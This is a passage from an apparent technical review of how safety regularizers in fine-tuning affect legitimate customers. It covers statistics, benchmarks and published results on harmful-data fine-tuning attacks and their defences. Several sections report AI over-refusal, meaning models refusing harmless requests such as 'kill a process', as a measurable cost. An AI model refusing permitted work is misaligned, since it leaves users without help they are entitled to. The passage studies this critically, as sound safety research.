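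The learning rate can affect scores as much as the regularizer does. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 papers proposing improvements to LoRA presented results at a single fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for standard LoRA and nine of the proposed improvements, the best scores were within 1–2% of each other, although some methods needed a rate ten times lower than others. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points at conventional rates. The gap closed when they used the same search to choose both rates, which they did on one of their two models. Neither paper is about safety regularizers, but a gap of 2 to 3 points is larger than five of the six capability costs in the table above.

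An unsuitable learning rate can bias the measured cost in either direction. A regularizer that shrinks the gradient may need larger steps or more passes through the data, and without them its cost will look too high. A low rate can also limit how much the model learns in the ordinary run without the regularizer, which makes the cost look too low. *DataRx* (2026) reports that the higher of two rates gave better accuracy on most tasks. Huang and colleagues chose a low rate for their survey's experiments partly because it kept the model from becoming much more harmful.

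The ordinary run should use the learning rate and number of passes that give the best task score, because that is the model the customer could have had. The regularized run should have its own search, limited to settings that meet the provider's safety target, since a high enough learning rate might overwhelm the penalty. Both searches should use the same number of trials, including any used to choose λ, and should select settings on data that is not in the final test.

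Qi, Panda and colleagues did not meet this condition, because they used the same learning rate for both methods on each model and three passes in every run. Only the constrained runs had a warm-up, but this made little difference to the capability cost. Ordinary fine-tuning with a warm-up scored 41.6% on the maths problems, which would make the cost 4.2 points instead of 4.3.

Results also vary with the random seed, which determines, for example, the order of the training examples. Alderete and colleagues trained most of their models with 15 seeds. They cite simulations in which comparisons based on one run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. The 2024 results are averages over three rounds, and Llama-2's two fine-tuned maths scores had standard deviations of only 0.4 and 0.3 points. The starting model's score also varied by 0.2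 points without any fine-tuning, so some of the variation must come from randomness in the answers. It is unclear whether the researchers retrained the models for each round.

### Which differences are too small to trust

Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 test items correctly. The standard error, the typical amount by which the score would change with a different 1,000 items, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or about one point.

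If the two models' scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 2.6 points on either side of the measured difference.

That is wider than any of the differences Wang and colleagues found on AG News at p = 0. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 90.9%. AsFT scored 0.4 points higher, Constrained SFT 0.7 lower, Safe LoRA 1.7 lower and their own method, PACT, 2.3 lower. All the scores are multiples of 0.1, which fits a test of 1,000 items. Based on these overall scores alone, each of the four methods could have no real effect on accuracy.

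Even the 4.3-point capability cost in the 2024 example is imprecise. If Qi, Panda and colleagues used all 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set, the same calculation gives an interval from 0.6 to 8.0 points, or about 4% to 49% of the tuning gain.

A paired test narrows the interval without any new data, because both models answer the same items and the difficulty of each item largely cancels out. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula. For each item, subtract the regularized model's score from the ordinary model's. If SD is the standard deviation of these differences and N the number of items, then

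standard error = SD / √N

95% confidence interval = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard error

Suppose the ticket-sorting firm has kept back 1,000 tickets. The ordinary model sorts 900 correctly and the regularized model sorts 880, so the estimated capability cost is two percentage points. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval is −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the true cost might be zero. But both models sorted the same tickets, so we can compare them ticket by ticket. Suppose only the ordinary model is correct on 35 tickets, and only the regularized model is correct on 15. The standard error then falls to 0.7 points and the interval narrows to 0.6 to 3.4, so the regularizer very probably made this model worse.

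A firm with fewer tickets will find it harder to detect a capability loss. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), an unpaired comparison with 164 questions and scores around 50% needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. The paper also finds that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question can reduce the noise a lot. The formula above becomes unreliable below a few hundred items, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a paired Bayesian method instead.

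The interval will also be too narrow if similar items are counted as independent. Ten near-identical complaints about one late delivery, for example, provide little more information than one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related items. It also cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

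That paper also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is known to be zero. A provider could adapt this by running ordinary fine-tuning twice with different seeds and calculating the capability cost of the second run relative to the first. If the two runs often differ by two points, a two-point drop with a regularizer is weak evidence that the regularizer caused it.

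A test can miss a real cost, so finding none does not show that there is none. To support a claim of no meaningful cost, Alderete and colleagues would fix a margin before the test, such as one point, and require the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores to fall inside it. If the two models disagree on 5% of items, this takes at least 1,350 items even if their scores are equal.

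Researchers could also help by publishing the smallest capability cost their test can reliably detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes this for model leaderboards, after finding that 11 of 40 rankings on one leaderboard were too close for the test to resolve. With the firm's 1,000 tickets and a standard error of 0.7, the smallest cost a paired test would detect four times out of five is about two points.

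### The trade-off curve

The cost also depends on the regularizer's strength. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested Constrained SFT by applying the same strength, β, to every token. The table shows Llama-2's maths accuracy after harmless fine-tuning and the attack success rate after separate fine-tuning runs on 100 harmful examples.

| Strength β | Maths accuracy | Capability cost | Attack success rate |
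|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 41.7% | 0 | 88.9% |
| 0.1 | 39.4% | 2.3 | 86.2% |
| 0.5 | 34.8% | 6.9 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 39.6 | 0.5% |

Plotting accuracy against attack success gives a trade-off curve. Raising the regularization strength from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts attack success by 79 points and lowers the legitimate customer's accuracy by 4.6 points. Raising it further to 2 removes most of the remaining risk but reduces accuracy by another 32.7 points.

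Most papers that compare methods report results for each at only one strength, which is usually not enough to rank them. In Wang and colleagues' AG News tests, PACT lowered the task score by 2.3 points at p = 0 and held attack success to 13.5% at p = 10% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Constrained SFT lowered the score by only 0.7 points, but attack success was 45.5%. A weaker PACT might have matched Constrained SFT's safety while lowering the score less than Constrained SFT did, or it might not. To find out, researchers would have to run each method at several strengths, choose a target for attack success in advance, and compare the drops in score at that target.

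Two methods can be ranked when one has both a smaller capability loss and a lower attack success rate. The standard version of Constrained SFT ranks above the uniform version at β = 0.5 because its capability loss (4.3 points) and attack success rate (4.6%) are both lower.

The points on a curve have sampling error too. *Safety Anchor* introduces a regularizer that keeps the model's internal state on a few harmful prompts close to that of the starting model. When 10% of the training data was harmful, the regularizer lowered the score on film reviews by 0.6 points at λ = 10, 0.5 at λ = 50 and 1.7 at λ = 200. The test had 872 reviews, so each score had a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the 0.1-point difference between λ = 10 and λ = 50 is probably noise.

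A trade-off curve measured on one model may not apply to another, so a provider would need to measure it for each model it offers. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically that when a method constrains the weights, the trade-off depends on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the starting model's weights.

### The worst tenth of customers

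The average capability cost in the 2024 table is 1.1 points. Two-thirds of the total comes from one row, Llama-2 on maths problems, and the two negative costs lower the average. The average is therefore a poor guide for a customer with that model and task.

Entesari and Fazlyab prove a general version of this point for safety losses on individual prompts, and the proof also applies to customers. If the average loss is at most μ, a fraction α of cases can still lose more than τ each, provided that α × τ is less than μ. With an average loss of one point, a tenth of customers could lose ten points each while everyone else loses nothing. At a provider with 5,000 customers, 500 firms would then have much worse models.

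Providers should therefore report the average capability loss among the worst-affected tenth of customers, alongside the average for all customers. They could also adapt Entesari and Fazlyab's measure, the share of cases that exceed a set limit, by reporting how many customers lose more than, say, a fifth of their tuning gain. Retraining every customer's model without the regularizer would be expensive, but a random sample of a few hundred jobs would probably be enough.

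Noise inflates the average capability cost for the worst-affected tenth of customers, because that group includes many whose measured cost is high only by chance. If the regularizer had no effect on any customer's scores and each measurement had a standard error of one point, the worst tenth would still appear to lose about 1.8 points on average. A provider can correct for this by identifying the worst tenth in one set of runs, then measuring those customers' capability costs again with new seeds and new test items.

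## Which benchmarks capture the cost and which miss it

The most visible damage a safety regularizer can do is to make a model worse at the customer's task. It can also weaken abilities the customer never trained but still relies on, such as following instructions, and increase over-refusal. Each kind of damage needs its own test. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists eleven benchmarks for judging defences. Four of them measure harmful answers, seven measure task skill or general ability, and none measures over-refusal.

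### Stand-ins for the customer's task

Researchers rarely have real customers' files, so they fine-tune on public datasets. Five of these are used often. The items in the table are invented, but they follow each dataset's format.

| Dataset | Input | Correct output | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | "Two hours I will never get back." | negative | Accuracy |
| AG News | "Oil prices climb after pipeline shuts" | Business (other labels: World, Sports, Sci/Tech) | Accuracy |
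| GSM8K | "A baker sells 48 rolls on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many is that in all?" | Worked steps ending in 72 | Accuracy of the final number |
| SAMSum | A chat in which Ana asks Ben to fetch a cake and he agrees to go at five | "Ben will fetch the cake for Ana at five." | ROUGE-1 |
| SQL Create Context | "How many staff are over 56?", with the definition of a table named staff | SELECT COUNT(*) FROM staff WHERE age > 56 | ROUGE-1 |

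SST-2 and AG News are the closest to the ticket-sorting firm's job, but they are easier because their labels are common words with obvious meanings and the model doesn't have to learn one firm's own conventions. In *SLDR*, which presents a method for repairing models after fine-tuning, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained four models of seven or eight billion parameters on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning brought all four to between 92% and 95% on SST-2, which leaves little room to tell two good methods apart.

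An easy test can still show a large loss, though. In the same experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the regularizer Lisa scored 17.9 points below ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2 and 12.6 points below it on AG News, but 4.6 points above it on GSM8K. The SST-2 gap was about as wide with no harmful data. Testing only on maths, with GSM8K, would have missed both losses.

GSM8K probably hid the loss because ordinary fine-tuning was a poor baseline. Five of the six earlier defences that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested scored higher on GSM8K than ordinary fine-tuning did. The most likely explanation is that Llama-3.1 could already solve most of the problems, and that training on GSM8K's terse solutions made it slightly worse. Any method that limited the effect of training would then seem to help. When ordinary fine-tuning lowers the score, the tuning gain is negative and the test can't show what a customer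 lost. Researchers should check that training on a dataset still improves the starting model before they use it to measure lost capability. Training on GSM8K did improve Llama-2, which gained 16 points in 2024.

GSM8K accuracy can also measure either how much general ability a model kept or how well it learned a customer's task, so readers need to know whether the model was fine-tuned on maths. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) tests a regularizer that penalises changes to the internal directions behind refusals. In one experiment, it trained models on ten harmful examples and no maths, then tested them on GSM8K. Those scores measure retained general ability, not how well the models learned a customer's task. A separate experiment in the paper used GSM8K as the training task.

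ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, suits neither of the datasets that use it. The most common software for computing it discards symbols, so a query ending in "age < 56" instead of the correct "age > 56" would get a perfect score, although it counts the wrong people. A regularizer could break a customer's queries in this way without lowering the score. Running each query on a database and comparing its results with the correct query's would catch the error.

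SAMSum is hard to score because two good summaries rarely use the same words. Ordinary fine-tuning scored about 52 with both Llama-2 and Gemma in 2024. *GradShield* (2026), another defence paper, reports a utility score of 0.53 for the newer Llama-3.1-8B. If that is the same measure, the score has barely changed between model generations and probably reflects word choice more than skill.

A regularizer may have the least to correct on the tasks that are easiest to score. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, for example, maths training left refusals mostly intact. A penalty on lost refusals should stay small when the task hardly disturbs them, and grow when a customer trains on open-ended writing. Researchers usually have a language model judge open-ended writing, which is less exact than checking a label. This explanation needs a direct test, because the 2024 results don't fit it neatly. In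 those results, Llama-2 lost the most on maths.

Nearly all of these experiments use open models of eight billion parameters or fewer, while OpenAI's guide lists GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions for customers to fine-tune. A stronger starting model can already label film reviews and solve school maths, so fine-tuning on these datasets improves it less, and a regularizer has less improvement to take away. The same model may still have a lot to learn from a firm's private archive. The performance loss measured on SST-2 therefore doesn't reliably predict the loss that firm would see.

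### Abilities the customer did not train

A firm that fine-tunes a model to sort tickets may also want it to explain a decision or draft a reply. Three general tests are common. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options in 14 subjects, from biology to philosophy, and many require several steps of reasoning. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. MT-Bench consists of short conversations with follow-up questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers on a ten-point scale.

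*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined how far such tests can stand in for one another. The study subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless text, and tried 40 training configurations for most combinations of model and method. It measured general ability with a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions and, for 48 combinations, compared the results with other tests. MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more in 28 of the 48. Scores on IFEval, MT-Bench, a maths test and a coding test each fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of those 28.

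This supports using MMLU-Pro to detect serious damage. But the percentages cover only the cases where the MMLU-Pro score fell, so they don't show that other abilities are intact whenever it holds steady. A drop of one or two points would also look like noise, because with 560 questions and a score near 45%, the standard error is about two points. LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, did not track MMLU-Pro at all, which should worry customers in specialised fields. IFEval and MT-Bench scores moved almost in step (a rank correlation of 0.92), so there is little reason to run both, and IFEval doesn't need a judge.

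Hossain and colleagues also found damage that a test of the customer's task could easily miss. TAR is not a regularizer, because it hardens a model before any customer fine-tunes it. The TAR model that its developers released scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, while the other released models with defences scored at least 40% and the undefended model about 45%. TAR failed to give the letter of an option, as the prompt required, in 22% of its answers. Its score rose to 24% when a language model graded the answers by meaning, so most of the loss was in the content of the answers and the rest was in their format. Both losses matter to a customer whose software expects a single letter or department name.

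Two other hardening methods, T-Vaccine and CTRL, scored only 7 to 9% on Llama models when Hossain and colleagues rebuilt them. The original T-Vaccine paper had measured ability only after fine-tuning on a downstream task. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data mix scored just as low as CTRL, so the method itself did not cause the low score. General tests therefore need an ordinary fine-tuning run as a baseline, for the same reason that task tests do.

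That baseline can also favour the regularizer. In the AWS test of comment sorting, training on customer data alone badly damaged the model's general knowledge. A model trained with a regularizer that limited that loss would score higher than the baseline on the general test.

### Over-refusal

XSTest is the usual test for over-refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives "kill a process", a routine computing task, as an example of a safe prompt. A good model answers the safe prompts and refuses the unsafe ones. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

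*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording in the harmful prompts used for safety training, which the model learns to treat as a reason to refuse. Regularizers that train on extra refusals, as Lisa does, seem most prone to this problem. A penalty that only keeps the model close to its starting point would be more likely to preserve the over-refusal already there.

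Task accuracy can't detect refusals of harmless requests. GSM8K and AG News contain few prompts that a cautious model would refuse, and a customer's own test set is little better. Suppose one support ticket in 500 contains a phrase like "your update killed my phone". A test of 1,000 tickets would include about two of these. If the model refused both, accuracy would fall by 0.2 points, a tenth of the smallest loss such a test can reliably detect. But a firm that handles 100,000 tickets a month would see about 200 refusals.

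Safety tests also miss needless refusals. As *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains, a refusal is safe content, so a classifier that looks for harmful text will approve it even when the request was harmless. Searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" works better but overlooks polite redirection. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) therefore uses a language model to sort answers into refusals and compliance. After safety training on a fixed refusal, the model in that study refused 9.2% of the safe XSTest prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which tests a training-time defence for code models, also counts partial refusals and unusable answers separately. Customers would want those figures too, since a partial answer may be no use to them.

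The comparison should include the starting model. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to make a model more compliant, so it may reduce over-refusal along with safety. A regularizer that preserved every refusal would then look worse than ordinary fine-tuning, even though it added none. Running XSTest on the starting model, the ordinarily fine-tuned model and the regularized model would separate the refusals the regularizer preserved from those it created.

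XSTest was written when models were much weaker, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) warns that its prompts may be getting too easy for the best ones. It can still show differences between training methods. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Qwen3-8B refused 25.2% of XSTest's safe prompts after safety training with helpful answers from an outside dataset. When those were replaced with checked answers that the model had written itself, the rate was 4.4%, but unsafe responses rose modestly.

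OR-Bench and *ORFuzz* (2025) are harder tests. OR-Bench has tens of thousands of machine-written prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, plus 600 toxic prompts as a control. ORFuzz repeatedly alters existing prompts to find harmless ones that models refuse. Ten models refused its 1,855 test cases 63.56% of the time on average. The rate is high because the search keeps prompts that provoke refusals, so ORFuzz is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but not for estimating how often a customer's users will meet a refusal.

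### Customers whose legitimate data looks harmful

The standard datasets are least representative of the customers a regularizer could hurt most, such as security companies, moderators, criminal defence lawyers and doctors.

The closest thing to a measurement of this cost comes from medicine. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter models on patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online consultation service. They varied the share of training devoted to safer medical examples while keeping the number of training steps fixed. They scored medical skill on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, and safety on PatientSafetyBench, which tests for faults such as overconfident diagnosis.

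| Share of safety examples | Llama: HealthBench | Llama: safe answers | Qwen: HealthBench | Qwen: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.9 | 38.0% | 33.5 | 69.7% |
| 50% | 21.3 | 55.6% | 34.2 | 78.5% |
| 100% | 19.8 | 74.7% | 33.0 | 86.3% |

Safety rose a great deal and medical skill hardly changed, even improving slightly at 50%, though every result comes from a single random seed. But the safety examples were themselves medical answers, most of them rewritten by a language model and many then checked by clinicians, so they taught the customer's task as well as safety. A penalty for drifting from the starting model teaches no medicine. The customer's data was also far from clean, since a language model rated only 28% of the original replies as relatively safe. The experiment shows that good domain examples can protect patients with little loss of medical skill, but it provides little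 evidence of how much skill a hospital's model would lose under a regularizer.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested a true regularizer on medical exam questions from MedQA, and ordinary LoRA did slightly better. But MedQA is a mild test, because few of its fixed-answer questions resemble anything a model would refuse.

There seems to be no published measurement of a regularizer's cost in security, moderation or law, but there is evidence from security and moderation that safety can conflict with legitimate work. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) introduces a training set of security material that resembles malicious requests. Models trained on it scored up to 92.5% on a security knowledge test but became easier to manipulate, so a provider would have reason to restrain this training. In moderation, *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that refuse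 to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language, even though the task is meant to reduce harm.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) fine-tuned models on 2,000 OR-Bench prompts with helpful answers and then tested them on XSTest. Models protected by the paper's own method, which acts before customization, wrongly refused fewer prompts after this training and still refused most unsafe ones. Researchers could repeat the training with and without a regularizer and also test answer quality. This would show how much worse the regularizer makes the model for a customer whose data is harmless but sounds dangerous.

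### Tests closer to current use

Customers now ask for more than labels and summaries. OpenAI's guide mentions training models to produce structured data and function calls. In a function call, the model names a piece of software to run and supplies the inputs in an exact format, so one polite sentence before the call can make it fail. Regularizers that limit changes to the opening words of an answer could well cause such failures, and a test that checks whether each call runs would reveal them.

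Of the tasks in the defence studies above, code generation is the closest to this kind of work. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained on the coding dataset Magicoder and tested on HumanEval, which runs the 164 short Python functions that a model writes. Their repair method matched ordinary fine-tuning at 59.76%, and a rival scored 59.15%, a difference of one function. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* also uses HumanEval.

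Benchmarks that ask for one short function don't show how small losses compound in the work of a coding agent, which may take dozens of steps to find and fix a fault in a large program. If each of 50 steps must succeed and each does so 99% of the time, the agent finishes 61% of its jobs. If a regularizer lowers the success rate per step to 98%, the agent finishes 36%, but a single-step benchmark would show only a one-point drop. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true loss would probably be smaller, but only a test of whole jobs can measure it. Work with long documents needs a similar test, with questions whose answers depend on passages many pages apart.

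Reinforcement fine-tuning needs a new baseline as well as new tests. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training favours those that score well. Many versions of this method already include a KL penalty to keep training stable. The baseline run should keep that penalty, so that the measured cost covers only what the provider added for safety. Huang and colleagues observed that most defences modify supervised fine-tuning, and results from those defences may not apply to reinforcement fine-tuning.

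### A minimum set of tests

Four tests, each run on the starting model, the ordinarily fine-tuned model and the regularized model, would cover most of what a legitimate customer can lose.

The first benchmark to use is the customer's own held-out data, because no public dataset can measure whether the model learned that customer's task. OpenAI advises customers to set aside part of the training file before the job starts, with the same variety of inputs and answers as the rest. The score should measure whether the output works in the customer's software, such as whether the software can read a label or whether a query returns the right rows. Researchers without access to customers should use at least one dataset with unusual labels and one with open-ended answers, and confirm that ordinary fine-tuning improves the score on both.

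MMLU-Pro is a reasonable choice for the general test, since a large drop in its score usually comes with a drop in other abilities. Using the full set of about 12,000 questions brings the standard error down to half a point. Grading each answer both strictly and by its meaning would show whether the model lost knowledge or only stopped following the format. A customer whose instructions change from one request to the next would learn more from IFEval.

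XSTest is a short, widely used test of over-refusal, so it takes little compute to run and its results are easy to compare. If the starting model refuses almost none of XSTest's safe prompts, OR-Bench or ORFuzz is more likely to show differences. A customer in a sensitive field should add a few hundred harmless requests from its own work, chosen because they sound alarming.

The safety test makes the other three meaningful, because a regularizer too weak to protect anyone would also do customers no harm. General scores can't replace it, because changes in ability and changes in harmfulness were only loosely related in the tampering experiments of Hossain and colleagues. The test should record both whether the model complied and whether the answer was harmful, since these can move in opposite directions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes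 a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose answers became less harmful over five passes of training while it complied with more requests. StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with its own grader, helps distinguish harmful answers from incompetent attempts at them because it gives low marks to vague or unconvincing answers.

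## What experiments have found about the size of the cost

Few published experiments include all four of those tests, but several report enough to calculate what a customer with harmless data would lose. In the PACT experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to label AG News articles by topic, using training data with no harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 83.2% to 90.9%, a tuning gain of 7.7 points. The last two columns show attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

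| Method | Accuracy | Share of gain lost | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.2% | – | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.9% | 0 | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Constrained SFT | 90.2% | 9% | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 89.2% | 22% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| AsFT | 91.3% | None (−5%) | 1.6% | 9.0% |
| PACT | 88.6% | 30% | 1.0% | 6.0% |

The shares are imprecise because all four differences in accuracy are within sampling error. PACT's share could be anywhere from zero to about two-thirds. There is a little more evidence that PACT lowers accuracy, because it also scored 1.6 points below ordinary fine-tuning when 5% of the data was harmful and 0.8 points below when 10% was. But the three comparisons probably use the same test articles, so they are not independent.

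The safeguards made almost no difference to safety on this task, because ordinary fine-tuning had barely changed the model's refusals. The HarmBench rates are all multiples of 0.5, which fits a set of 200 requests, so PACT's two-point advantage over ordinary fine-tuning would be four answers. The benefit appears only when a customer's file contains harmful data. With 10% harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the HarmBench rate to 95%, while PACT held it to 13.5%. A provider that applied PACT to everyone would lower the news customer's accuracy by perhaps two points to protect against harmful data in other customers' files.

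The same paper has firmer evidence of lost accuracy on film reviews (SST-2), though only when 10% of the training data was harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 87.2% to 95.9%. Constrained SFT, Safe LoRA and PACT each ended three to four points lower, losing 35% to 41% of the gain, which is more than sampling error would explain on 872 reviews. AsFT ended only 0.5 points lower. But AsFT and Safe LoRA gave almost no protection here, since both models answered more than 93% of HarmBench requests, compared with 20.5% for PACT.

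### Why one method lost the whole gain

The largest loss in the PACT experiments was on maths word problems (GSM8K), again with 10% harmful data. Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.6% before fine-tuning and 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. PACT reached 80.9%, AsFT 80.5% and Safe LoRA 73.7%. Constrained SFT lost the entire 25-point gain. It scored 56.0%, solving eight fewer of the 1,319 problems than the starting model, and the model trained with it still answered 80% of the HarmBench requests. In its developers' own tests on harmless data, constrained SFT had lost about a quarter of the gain on Llama-2 and none on Gemma.

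Wang and colleagues did not investigate the discrepancy, but their other experiments test two possible explanations. Harmful data alone probably doesn't explain it, because on AG News the method lost about as much with 10% harmful data (0.6 points) as with none (0.7). However, they did not run the maths test on clean data. The choice of model matters. With the same training recipe and maths problems, Constrained SFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.0 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by 2.9 on Gemma-2-9B, but on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B it lost 2.7 of the 3.6 points that ordinary fine-tuning gained.

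So the problem lies with Qwen2.5-7B or with how the experiment scored its answers. The scoring may well be the cause. In the ASCENT experiments, Qi, Wang and colleagues measured the same starting model at 86.4% on GSM8K, 30 points higher than Wang and colleagues did. Yet both teams measured it at exactly 83.2% on AG News, where the answer is a single label. A model can solve a maths problem and still get no credit if it writes the final number in a form the scoring program does not recognise. If that happened often, much of the 25-point gain came from learning the answer format, and the model may have learned little maths.

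That would also explain why Constrained SFT did so badly. It keeps the first five tokens of each answer close to what the starting model would have written, and an answer that opens in the old style will probably continue in it. That would leave the final score almost equal to the starting score. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Researchers could regrade the answers with a judge that reads them for meaning, or repeat the run without the constraint on the opening tokens.

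The effects of learning rate and training length are also untested. Wang and colleagues used one rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, for every method, and trained for three passes through 5,000 examples, about 7,500 steps. Constrained SFT shrinks the gradient as training proceeds, so it might have needed a higher rate or more steps. Until someone varies these settings, the 25.7-point loss is a poor estimate of the usual loss from Constrained SFT. It is still a warning for customers who fine-tune mainly to get a particular output format.

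### A broader test on harmless data

In the broader ASCENT experiments, Qi, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 2,000 harmless examples from each of four tasks and tested them on 500 more. The tasks were AG News, GSM8K, the SAMSum chat summaries and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The largest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters.

The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 20.3 points, but that is relative to the starting model. It comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B on SAMSum, where ordinary fine-tuning alone gained 19.8 points. The paper tabulates ordinary fine-tuning for two of the four models, which makes it possible to calculate the capability cost. (For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, a chart shows the same general pattern.)

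| Model and task | Starting model | Ordinary | Safe LoRA | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAMSum | 28.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 78.6 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenBookQA | 77.6 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, SAMSum | 26.5 | 46.3 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AG News | 85.6 | 93.4 | 92.6 | 94.6 |
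| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, OpenBookQA | 94.0 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 96.6 |

Safe LoRA lowered scores by 1.4 points on average. Three other methods that restrict changes to the weights, SaLoRA, GuardSpace and SPA, lowered them by 0.7 to 1.0 points. ASCENT scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in all eight rows, by 0.9 points on average. It also made the models much safer. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama's attack success rate was 24% before fine-tuning, 29% to 39% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 2.5% to 9.5% with ASCENT. Across the two models, Safe LoRA's rates were only 1.5 to 6.5 points below those of ordinary fine-tuning.

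A safeguard that improves both safety and performance on the customer's task would settle most of the argument about cost, so the result needs careful checking. The individual differences are small, since 0.6 points on a 500-item test is three answers. Eight improvements out of eight are unlikely to be chance, but the researchers used a single fixed sample of training and test examples for each task.

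One of the researchers' controls is hard to reconcile with their main result. When they kept ASCENT's periodic corrections towards safety but removed its damping of the customer's update, task scores fell an average of 6.6 points below ordinary fine-tuning. The damping therefore appears to raise the customer's task scores by about 7.5 points, far more than one would expect from its formula. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

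The ordinary runs may also have trained the model too little, which would understate the cost. They ran for only 80 steps at a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, a twelfth of the rate in the PACT experiments.

Two further experiments show that ASCENT still involves a trade-off between safety and learning. Correcting the weights every 4 steps instead of every 16 lowered attack success by another 1.5 to 2.8 points, averaged over the four models, but also lowered task scores by about 2 points. A cruder control, which applied the full safety gradient at each correction without damping, lowered task scores by 12.7 points on average. On maths, Llama fell from a starting score of 82.4% to 73.0%, and Qwen3 from 92.4% to 82.0%.

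### The same regularizer on different models

Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on refusals, can lower task performance much more on some models than on others. In the SLDR experiments, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on clean SST-2 data. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 92.4% and Lisa 73.7%, a difference of 18.7 points. With 10% harmful data, Lisa lowered the score by 19.0 points on Llama-3-8B, 10.3 on Mistral-7B and 1.3 on Qwen2.5-7B.

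A second team found a similar loss on Llama-3.1. In an appendix to the PACT paper, fine-tuning with Lisa on data that was 10% harmful raised accuracy on AG News from 75.9% to 79.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.5% in a nearly identical run, whose training file also contained some adversarial prompts. By that comparison, Lisa lost 10.1 points, or about three-quarters of the gain. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues had found a 12.6-point loss on the same model and dataset, so this is one of the few large losses that two teams have observed.

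But a third team found almost no drop in task scores on other models. In the BECON experiments, Nguyen and colleagues ran Lisa on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B with 20% harmful data, and it scored less than a point below ordinary fine-tuning on both SST-2 and AG News. They did the safety training themselves, whereas the other two teams started from the developers' chat models. That may partly explain the different result, along with differences in the models and training settings. A provider that measures a small drop with Lisa on one model therefore has little basis for assuming the same drop on its next one.

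The clean SST-2 test also covered other defences. STAR-DSS, which changes the safety objective during training, scored 7.7 points below ordinary fine-tuning. BDS, which rates the training examples for safety and adjusts their influence, scored the same as ordinary fine-tuning. SLDR scored 92.1%, which was 0.3 points lower, or three fewer reviews classified correctly.

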